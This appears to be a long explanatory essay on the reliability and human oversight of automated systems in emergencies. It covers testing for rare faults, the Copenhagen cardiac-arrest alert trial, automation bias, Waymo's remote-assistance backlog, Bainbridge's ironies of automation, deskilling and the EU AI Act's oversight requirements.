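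CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages. If the first stage had covered 1% of the computers and the company had noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But CrowdStrike uses these updates to respond quickly to new attacks, and staging would leave the other 99% waiting for protection. An hour's delay matters little for most updates, but it might be too long against an attack as fast as SQL Slammer.

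### Why tests miss rare faults

Falcon's new feature had passed its tests. A machine with a learned mistake can also pass its tests, because a fault that appears once in thousands of emergencies will probably not appear in a few hundred trials.

Suppose a machine fails in a proportion p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials with no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below:

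3 / n

To show that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the machine fails once during the test, they need about 47,000 trials in total. The limit of about one in 560 for Auto GCAS comes from the same calculation.

Showing that a fault in a self-driving car is rare takes many millions of miles of driving. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Luu notes that the October accident was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles of driving. In 5 million miles, a fault that occurs once every 10 million miles has about a 39% chance of appearing, and one that occurs once every 100 million has about a 5% chance. To show that the rate was below one in 10 million, the company would have needed 30 million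 miles without such a collision, all with the same software, because strictly, each update that changes how the car drives restarts the count.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, each with a wildcard in the 21st field. Running them a million times would have produced a million passes, and the formula would have put the failure rate below 3 in a million. Similarly, thousands more asthma patients who had received intensive care would have seemed to confirm that asthma lowers the risk.

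A well-chosen test can find a fault that a million random tests miss. A single case with a real condition in the 21st field would have crashed the program, and CrowdStrike now runs such a test for every field. But someone has to suspect where a fault might be to choose a test that finds it. Tests chosen this way also can't show how often the program fails, because testers pick the cases for their difficulty, not for how often they occur.

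### Correcting every copy

Once someone finds a mistake in a machine's software, a single update can remove it from every copy, whereas human operators who share a misconception each have to unlearn it. In March 2023 a Cruise taxi ran into the back of a bendy bus because its software had mispredicted how the bus would move. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed in April, covered 300 vehicles with the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the US road safety regulator's form for the same recall, states that all of them had the corrected software by 25 March, two days after the collision.

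A company can delay a correction, as Cruise did after the October accident. Luu's notes record that its safety and engineering staff raised the question of grounding the fleet the next day, and that two senior executives refused. The company took three weeks to study whether the fault could recur, and paused its driverless cars on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists the affected software as dating from October 2021, so some version of the defect had been on the road for nearly two years before anyone found it.

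Cruise at least knew there had been an accident, but some learned mistakes leave no such sign. If a hospital sent home a patient with asthma and the patient died, the staff might see it as one more death from pneumonia and not suspect the machine. To find the pattern, somebody would have to compare patients whom the machine had handled differently.

Correcting a learned mistake can also be harder than correcting a line of code. Developers usually have to retrain the model on new examples and then repeat the earlier tests, because retraining may change its responses to other emergencies. The channel that delivers corrections to every copy can also deliver a new fault to all of them, as CrowdStrike's did. The computers that crashed could not receive the repair over the internet, so staff had to go to each one. Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were online again.

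A quick correction helps more when the copies encounter the flaw's trigger one at a time, because an update after the first accident can prevent most of the others. If a hurricane triggers the flaw at 1,000 sites in one afternoon, the update can help only in later hurricanes.

### Simulating rare emergencies

Simulation could supply the extreme events that training data lack before anyone is hurt. Developers can simulate a rare collision 10,000 times overnight with different speeds, weather and positions. They can also test actions that nobody took in real life, such as not evacuating the town by the river, whose results no records can show. Cruise used simulation after the October accident to work out when the fault might recur, and concluded that with its corrected software the car would have stayed still.

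A simulator contains only what its makers put into it. Suppose it accurately represents 95% of the emergencies that a machine will meet, and the machine passes 30,000 simulated trials without a failure. Testers can then be confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for those emergencies, but they have learned nothing about the other 5%. If the machine failed in all of those, its overall failure rate would be just over 5%, about 500 times what the test suggested. Running another million simulated trials would barely change that figure, but adding half of the missing cases to the simulator could halve it.

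People choose what to add, and they tend to leave out what seems absurd. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through an impact like the one in October. He advises developers not to let their own sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety engineering. The simulated physics also has to be right. A simulator that showed the woman's exact position, ignoring how the car's body blocked its lidar, would have made the collision look easy to classify.

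## Whether a human check improves the response

Some mistakes that a machine has learned will get past every test and simulation, and the usual safeguard is a person who can catch them while the machine is in use. This check can also fail. In experiments, people have dismissed correct warnings and followed bad instructions.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

The most informative test of a human check in real emergencies took place at Copenhagen's ambulance service. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a 16-month randomised trial of the system that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It worked as follows:

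1. The system listened to each call. Once a second, it estimated from everything said so far the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest.
2. When the probability passed a set threshold, a program assigned the call at random to one of two groups.
3. In one group, a prominent alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not display it.
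4. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it, or heed it by sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.
5. The researchers later checked a national registry to find out which patients had really been in cardiac arrest.

The hidden alerts are a clever part of the design, because they show what the machine would have done alone without letting it act. Over the 169,049 calls that the system processed, it compared with the dispatchers like this:

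| | System | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of alarms that were real arrests | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The system missed fewer arrests but raised about six times as many false alarms. If dispatchers had combined its sensitivity with their own caution, the alerts should have helped them. The 654 real arrests in the randomised comparison show little sign of that:

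| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests that dispatchers recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to the system's alert | 83 s | 80 s |
| Average time to the dispatcher's recognition | 103 s | 102 s |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15), and dispatchers who saw the alerts were no faster to recognise an arrest, even though the alert came about 20 seconds before they did so. Dispatchers in the two groups were about equally likely to start telling the caller how to do chest compressions.

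The alerts may still have helped. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with anything from a 2 percentage point drop in recognition to a 7-point gain. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these arrests without help, so a gain that large turned out to be impossible.

That 90.5% is much higher than the dispatchers' 77.5% over all calls because the trial randomised only calls the system had flagged. Arrests that were easy for the machine to recognise seem to have been mostly easy for people too. The machine also missed 15% of arrests, and its alerts could not help dispatchers with those.

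The same dispatchers took calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts they saw and also done better on calls where the alerts were hidden. That would make the measured benefit of the alerts smaller than the real one.

### The price of obeying every alert

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the group that saw the alerts and 32 in the group that did not. They would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses to patients who were not in arrest, about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

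There were many more false alerts, 4,283 in all. But in nearly two-thirds of those calls, dispatchers had sent the full response anyway, presumably because the patient seemed gravely ill. The other 1,519 would have increased the service's urgent ambulance responses by 2.7%, or about three a day in a region of 1.8 million people.

Whether to accept 28 needless responses for one more recognised arrest depends on the action threshold, and so on how much a recognition is worth. Recognition does not guarantee survival. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025), a review, cites survival rates between 3.1% and 20.4% in registries around the world. Suppose that recognising an arrest during the call raises the patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. The 54 recognitions would then save about 3 lives, with more than 500 additional responses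 for each life saved. Some services have enough ambulances to do this easily. In others, one of those responses would take the only ambulance available for the next real arrest.

The results also don't support replacing the dispatchers. The system was down for about a quarter of all calls because its server was too small. Including those calls, it would have caught only about 64% of cardiac arrests, fewer than the dispatchers did.

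### Why the alerts changed so little

In the group that saw the alerts, 82% of them were false. False alerts this frequent can lead dispatchers to ignore the true ones too. Blomberg and colleagues recommend making the system more specific, and say they should have given dispatchers more training in how to use it.

Training might have raised compliance, but it's not obvious how much compliance to aim for. A dispatcher who obeys every alert adds nothing to the machine's judgement, but ignoring every alert would waste that judgement. To provide a useful check, the dispatcher has to be able to tell true alerts from false ones.

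The alerts may also have come too late to help much. By the time one appeared, the dispatcher had been on the call for well over a minute and in most cases was about to reach the same conclusion. Advice can save more time when people are waiting for it. Puticiu and colleagues describe a system in central Taiwan that reads heart tracings from ambulances for signs of a major heart attack. It cut the time to a diagnosis from 113 seconds to 37.

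Other studies of emergency calls in the review compare the machine with dispatchers instead of testing the two together. In one study of 851 cardiac arrests, the machine identified 36% within the first minute and dispatchers identified 25%. These results are encouraging for recognition, but the Copenhagen system also looked better than the dispatchers before its trial. Puticiu and colleagues describe that trial as validating live support and cite the 93.1% and 90.5%, but they don't mention that the difference could be due to chance.

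### A robot that had already gone wrong

The opposite failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied something close to it in a mock fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016).

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer filled in a survey with the conference room door shut, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit up and pointing to an exit at the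 back of the building. Exit signs marked the way the volunteer had come in.

The main experiment had 26 participants. Thirteen had seen the robot guide them efficiently and 13 had seen it take a roundabout route, according to co-author Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. All 26 followed the robot.

The team then tested 16 other people with robots that failed more seriously. According to Wagner's slides, 5 people had a robot that could not move and 6 had one that gave wrong directions during the fire, which leaves 5 whose robot had apparently broken down. Some of the volunteers saw the robot point to a dark room blocked by furniture. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment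 followed the robot, so the 5 who did not must all have been among the 16.

The groups are small, so even with 13 out of 13, the true share of people who would follow a robot after seeing it guide badly could be as low as about four in five. Most of the volunteers were students, and they rated the emergency low for realism, according to Wagner's slides. They may have assumed that nobody at a university would lead them into danger. In the main experiment the robot also pointed to a real exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. The best evidence of automation bias is that most of the handful of people the robot directed to the dark room did not leave by the safe way they had come in.

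The slides also report that few participants noticed the exit sign, because they were watching the robot. The sign could have shown them that the robot was wrong. In online simulations without a realistic emergency, by contrast, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in an evacuation tend to be tense and confused, and to react to a robot without considering how well it performs.

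Two trials suggest that doctors can gain little from access to an accurate AI model and still be misled by a model's errors. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, although GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan a chatbot's recommendations and planted errors in half of the cases for one group. That group's diagnoses were about 73% accurate, compared with 85% for doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI.

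### When people and AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 earlier experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Two of the experiments show how the result could go either way:

| Accuracy | Person | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
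| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People overruled the AI too often when it was right about the hotel reviews, but with the birds they overruled it mostly when it was wrong. Across the meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI likewise tended to gain when the people were better at the task and to lose when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task is also good at noticing when the AI has failed at it.

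These findings weaken the case for human approval. As machines improve, people become less able to check them, and an approval step would block more right actions and catch fewer wrong ones. But the average results don't settle whether approval helps in emergencies. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and few involved danger or severe time pressure. They also mostly measured accuracy, whereas stopping one irreversible disaster may justify a hundred needless delays.

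The comparison with "whichever was better" also requires knowing which one was better. In Copenhagen, the system was better than the dispatchers at avoiding missed cardiac arrests but worse at avoiding needless ambulances, so the answer depends on which error matters more.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did relatively better at creating something than at choosing between options. The relief workers in Nepal rewrote a machine's draft plans, which is closer to creating something than a dispatcher's task of accepting or rejecting an alert. Editing a plan requires a person to go through its parts, which they could skip if they only had to approve it.

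People's satisfaction with a machine's advice is a poor guide to whether person and machine work well together. In *Decision-making in disaster operations*, Simões-Marques, Teodoro and Nunes had people play disaster managers in a tabletop exercise, first without a system's advice and then with it. Participants relied more on intuition as the scenarios became more complex. They accepted the system's recommendations as good enough and found decisions easier with them. They might have felt the same about bad recommendations, as the doctors in Pakistan apparently did.

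### How long drivers need to take over a car

A person may know when to overrule a machine but not have time to do it. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over.

In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of requests for drivers to take over from automated cars. Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

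When nothing was urgent, drivers could take much longer. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in 2017 that they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, a car covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds and 771 metres in 25.7.

A driver can also hold the wheel without being in control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. A driver who grabs the wheel after 3 seconds could therefore pass a test of response time and still steer badly around an obstacle.

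Designers have to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. International rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. That is enough time for most drivers, but not for the slowest. If the car detects a danger only 4 seconds ahead, it has to brake or steer without waiting for the driver. Measurements of response times come mostly from simulators, where participants knew that something was likely to happen. Drivers who have gone months without a request to take over may respond more slowly, even if they have lost no skill.

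### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

A driverless taxi can make time for a human check by stopping and waiting for advice from remote staff. This works well as long as few taxis need advice at once.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed. Some taxis stood waiting and added to the traffic jams.

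Waymo (2026), in a filing to the state's transport regulator, gives more detail:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo's taxis begin to meet dark traffic lights, without notable problems |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of taxis to depots |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its taxis spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights. After over 96% of these stops, the taxi drove on by itself.

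The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a less favourable account. It reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 taxis by hand, and that Waymo's taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled taxis probably counts stops rather than individual taxis. San Francisco has told the regulator that the city's records cannot fully show how driverless cars affected emergency services that day.

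The city's dispatchers also had to wait to reach someone who could move a taxi out of an ambulance's way. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

### Why the queue grew so quickly

A queue of this kind can appear suddenly. Suppose that 10 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. The backlog depends on how many requests arrive:

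backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

On a normal day, 5 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. In a power cut, 25 arrive each minute, 5 more than can be answered, so after 55 minutes 275 taxis are waiting. The last of them will wait nearly 14 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds. At 15 requests a minute, three times the normal rate, no backlog would have built up, so an operator who had watched the system cope with small power cuts could easily have concluded that it would cope with a large one.

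These numbers are invented, because Waymo didn't report in either account how many requests the taxis made or how many staff were on duty that evening. Its later staffing gives some idea of the scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 taxis. If one taxi in ten requested help at once, each worker would have more than four requests to handle.

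One taxi's request for help can also lead to more, because a taxi that waits at a junction holds up others behind it, which may then ask for help too. In an analysis, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cites pictures of taxis blocking other taxis. It argues that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular taxis first, which is hard for remote staff who handle each taxi separately.

Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise accident, told Fortune (2025) that the taxis' problems during the power cut looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Each taxi behaved cautiously, as its designers intended. But the power cut affected all the taxis at once, and they all depended on the same group of people. A human check that works for one machine at a time can fail when many machines need it at once.

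Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its taxis ask less often. With the second change, one human judgement about a region replaces many about individual junctions. This should prevent most of the backlog, but a mistaken judgement would affect every taxi in the region.

Whether the change reduces safety depends on how often the remote staff had prevented a bad crossing, which Waymo doesn't report. The check delayed the cars and prevented very little if staff confirmed nearly every request, but if they stopped one crossing in a hundred, the company would need another way to prevent those crossings.

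### What a checker needs

A checker needs information that the machine has not already used. In Copenhagen, just under 18% of the system's alerts were real arrests. Suppose that a dispatcher who sees an alert asks whether the patient is breathing normally. Suppose also that the answer is "no" for 90% of patients in arrest and 20% of the others. Then, for each answer:

- "No": odds of an arrest = (18% × 90%) : (82% × 20%) = about 1 : 1
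- "Yes": odds of an arrest = (18% × 10%) : (82% × 80%) = about 1 : 36

One question splits the alerts into a group in which half are real and another in which fewer than 3% are. A dispatcher who only listened again to the words the system had already analysed would probably learn much less. The same applies to a reactor operator who checks the machine's diagnosis against the same faulty gauge the machine used. A second sensor, a telephone call or a view through a window can provide evidence that the machine didn't use, which gives the person a better chance of catching its mistakes.

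The check also has to fit into the time available, unless it can overlap with the action, as when someone verifies smoke while a fire engine is on its way. In Copenhagen, the system could send the ambulance as soon as it raised an alert, and the dispatcher could then ask about breathing and recall the crew if the answer was reassuring. A patient in cardiac arrest would gain about 20 seconds, but crews would set out unnecessarily about three more times a day, though many of these trips would be short.

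Finally, the number of requests has to stay within what the staff can handle, even on the worst day. Copenhagen's system raised only about 12 alerts a day, which caused no difficulty. Waymo's staff could handle a normal day but fell behind on an exceptional one. Planners need to know how many machines could request help at once because of a single event, and what each machine should do if nobody answers. A taxi could pull over to the kerb instead of waiting in the junction, if it can find a space.

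These conditions make a useful check possible but don't guarantee one. In the mock fire, the marked exit gave volunteers information independent of the robot, and they had time to look at it and only one robot to judge. Nearly all of them still followed the robot or waited beside it. Robinette proposes that robots tell people when not to trust them, but a machine can do this only if it can detect its own errors, and the chatbots that missed psychiatric emergencies were highly confident every time.

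An emergency service can test whether its staff check the machine's recommendations by planting errors among them during drills, as Qazi and colleagues did with doctors. The drills should also include correct recommendations that look odd, because a checker who rejects everything unusual will catch every planted error but also block the machine's best advice. Suppose staff catch 2 of 20 planted errors and reject 4 of 20 correct recommendations. If the machine is right 95% of the time, then over 200 recommendations those staff would stop about one wrong action and block about 38 right ones.

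## What reliance does to human control

People who rarely see a machine make an error get little practice in catching one, so relying on the machine can gradually make them worse at supervising it. Two pioneers of computing argued about human control of fast machines in the journal *Science* in 1960.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of a machine even if they were free to switch it off. A fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to prevent a disaster. He compared this to a car that hits a wall before the driver reacts.

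Wiener distinguished being able to act from knowing when to act. In one form of ataxia, a patient's muscles may be healthy but give no sense of the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. An operator who has a working stop button but doesn't know when to press it has much the same problem. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines must keep pace with the machines' performance.

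Part of Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known program of this kind, replied in September. The core of his answer, quoted on Today in Science History's page *Arthur L. Samuel*, was that "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are ones the programmer specified in advance, or ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. Years later, Samuel wrote that he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener as much as he did and still write a satisfactory review.

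Samuel is right that a machine's emergency response comes from the people who specify it. A reactor's protection system drops the control rods at a limit that engineers chose, and those engineers can answer for it. But people do not foresee everything that follows from what they specify. The program in the pneumonia project learned to treat asthma as a good sign, which nobody at the hospitals wanted, even though people had supplied all the records it learned from.

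Wiener is right about timing, because knowing that a mistake came from the programmer does not help anyone stop it in the two seconds the machine takes to act. The two positions are compatible. If people determine a machine's behaviour in advance and cannot correct it during the event, they have to exercise most of their control before they know what the emergency will be.

### Bainbridge's ironies

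Some emergencies leave enough time for a person to take over, but that person may have lost the skills to do it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how this happens in factories and power plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

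Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, when something is wrong and the plant needs better control than usual. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran processes by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without it.

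Monitoring an automated plant is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep looking effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

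Automation can reduce the number of failures and still increase the harm. In a hypothetical plant with 95 easy faults and 5 hard ones a year, a machine takes over the easy faults, and the operators get worse at the hard ones because they no longer practise on the easy ones.

| | Operators handle everything | Machine handles easy faults |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on easy faults | 2% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate on hard faults | 30% | 50% |
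| Failures a year | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Harm, if a hard failure counts ten times | 16.9 | 25.5 |

Bainbridge's recommendations depend on how fast a failure develops, and she does not call for a return to manual control. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She says engineers should not build a plant if they cannot provide that response and a failure would do unacceptable harm. For slower failures, she recommends that operators practise, either by controlling the plant manually for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also have to practise general strategies. The most reliable machines may require the most spending on training, because they need people least often.

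### Measured loss of skill

A 2014 experiment with airline pilots supports part of this account. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even among pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the mental work of flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

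Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann also found a loss of handling skill in a study published in 2016, in which 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two groups differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that lack of practice caused the whole gap. This larger study is the better evidence on handling, while the smaller one suggests that a pilot who still flies smoothly may have become slow to diagnose a fault.

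The most discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations that doctors had carried out without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

| | Examinations without AI | Doctors found an adenoma |
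|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

A drop of 6 percentage points within months is large, and the doctors were experienced. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and doctors may have used the AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the second figure without any loss of skill. The result justifies a controlled study, but it doesn't establish how quickly AI erodes skill.

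None of these studies measured performance in real emergencies. The effect could be smaller there, because people already get little practice at rare events. Staff who take a resuscitation course lose much of the skill within months, even if no machine has replaced them. The danger is greater where routine cases train people for the hard ones, as ordinary house fires train a fire commander. A service that gave all its ordinary calls to machines would eventually run out of people with the experience Klein's commanders relied on.

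### Why reliance is hard to reverse

Relying on a machine also changes the organisation, so it can't always go back to its old methods when the machine performs poorly. This makes the loss of skill matter more. Suppose that 12 dispatchers each handle 5 emergency calls an hour, and 60 calls arrive each hour. A machine takes over two-thirds of the calls and does well, so the service does not replace 8 dispatchers when they retire, shortens the training course and gets rid of the paper maps.

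Five years later, investigators find that the machine underestimates a certain kind of emergency. The director can still switch it off, but 4 dispatchers can answer only 20 calls an hour, which leaves 40 people waiting after the first hour. Withdrawing the machine makes sense only if:

harm from keeping the machine > harm from working without it

If the fault causes 10 deaths a year, and working without the machine would have caused 3 a year when the service was fully staffed, the director should have switched it off then. If staff cuts have since raised that 3 to 40, the director should keep a machine that everyone knows is faulty, at least until the service has hired and trained more people. Each cut probably looked reasonable at the time, because it saved money in that year's budget and the extra deaths would occur only if the machine had to be switched off.

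Some organisations have tried to reverse such cuts in navigation. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the course back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could attack the satellites or their signals. Britain ended eLoran, a navigation service using ground-based radio transmitters, at the end of 2015, and in 2023 the government proposed developing a new one. Restoring a network of transmitters takes years, so it is harder than restoring a course, which takes instructors and a few hours of each student's time.

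In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. They could do this because the switches still worked manually and the companies still employed people who knew how to operate them.

Some manual skills are not worth keeping. No crew could lower a reactor's control rods by hand as fast as gravity does. Practising it would therefore add little, and a second automatic system is a better backup. Manual capacity is most valuable when people could still act in time, as in Ukraine. A service that wants to keep that capacity has to test it, for instance by running a shift without the machine. Callers would then get slower service for a few hours. If the director considers this too dangerous, that suggests the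 service already depends heavily on the machine.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a person needs in order to oversee a machine effectively:

- *Causal power*: the person can change what the machine does or what results from it.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy.
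- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or hours of monotony can prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and that effective oversight also requires good intentions. Each condition is a matter of degree, so someone with imperfect knowledge can still be effective if they know enough for the task.

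Suppose a trained system protects a regional electricity grid. When it predicts that a fault will spread, it disconnects some districts to save the rest, and it finishes in two seconds. An operator in the control room has a button that cancels the action.

The button gives the operator very little causal power. Sterz and colleagues accept that a split-second reaction can be a real decision, such as hitting a stop button when a factory robot is about to injure someone. An operator who was already watching might react in time too. But for anyone who has to look up first, the button is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", which only seems to let a person make a difference.

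The operator's lack of knowledge is a bigger problem. The factory worker can see the robot's arm and the person in its way, but the grid operator would have to know what fault the system had predicted, how likely it was to spread, and whether the districts included a hospital or people who depend on ventilators at home. Nobody can learn this in two seconds, so an operator who cancelled by reflex would be guessing and could black out the whole region.

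The operator's self-control is in doubt because they have to stay alert through weeks of waiting for an event that may occur once a month, far beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Even active checking can wear people down. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which subject experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many went through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

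The two-second limit leaves only the operator's intentions unaffected, and good intentions alone can't keep the power on. On Sterz and colleagues' account, the operator is not morally responsible for what the system does in those two seconds, regardless of the job description.

### Oversight before and after the event

If nobody can oversee the action while it happens, the conditions have to hold for people who work before or after it:

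| Condition | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Engineers limit how many districts the system may disconnect | The grid company or regulator withdraws its authority |
| Knowledge | Testers simulate faults, and planners list hospitals and home ventilators | Investigators use records that the system cannot edit |
| Self-control | Staff have months to decide, and can refuse a rushed deadline | Investigators have time and protection from pressure |
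| Intentions | Someone who gains nothing from the launch approves it | Someone independent of the company leads the investigation |

People who do this work can know far more than the operator in the control room, because they can consult specialists and repeat tests. But their interests may conflict. A manager who approves the system may also have to meet a launch date, and senior executives at Cruise at first refused to ground the fleet. An operator whose own district is about to lose power, by contrast, has an obvious motive to get the decision right. Gaube and colleagues add a third kind of oversight to the real-time and systemic kinds. They call it compliance oversight, and it is done by people whose job is to enforce rules and contracts. In their example, a hospital's compliance officer responds to patient reports by ordering that a model be retrained.

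When oversight moves away from the event, the limits people set in advance can miss something about the actual emergency, like the festival in the village below the dam. Nobody can correct them within two seconds, so Petrov's doubts would have come too late.

Oversight after the event also does nothing for the people already harmed. The number of wrong actions before a correction is roughly:

actions per day × share that are wrong × days until withdrawal

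If copies of the grid system act 40 times a day across a continent and a flaw makes 1 action in 200 wrong, taking 30 days to find and remove the flaw allows about 6 wrong actions. Taking 5 days allows about 1, so fast investigation can provide some of the protection that the operator's veto would have provided. But if the first wrong action is a catastrophe, investigation comes too late, and all the protection has to come from limits that people set in advance.

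### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

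- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

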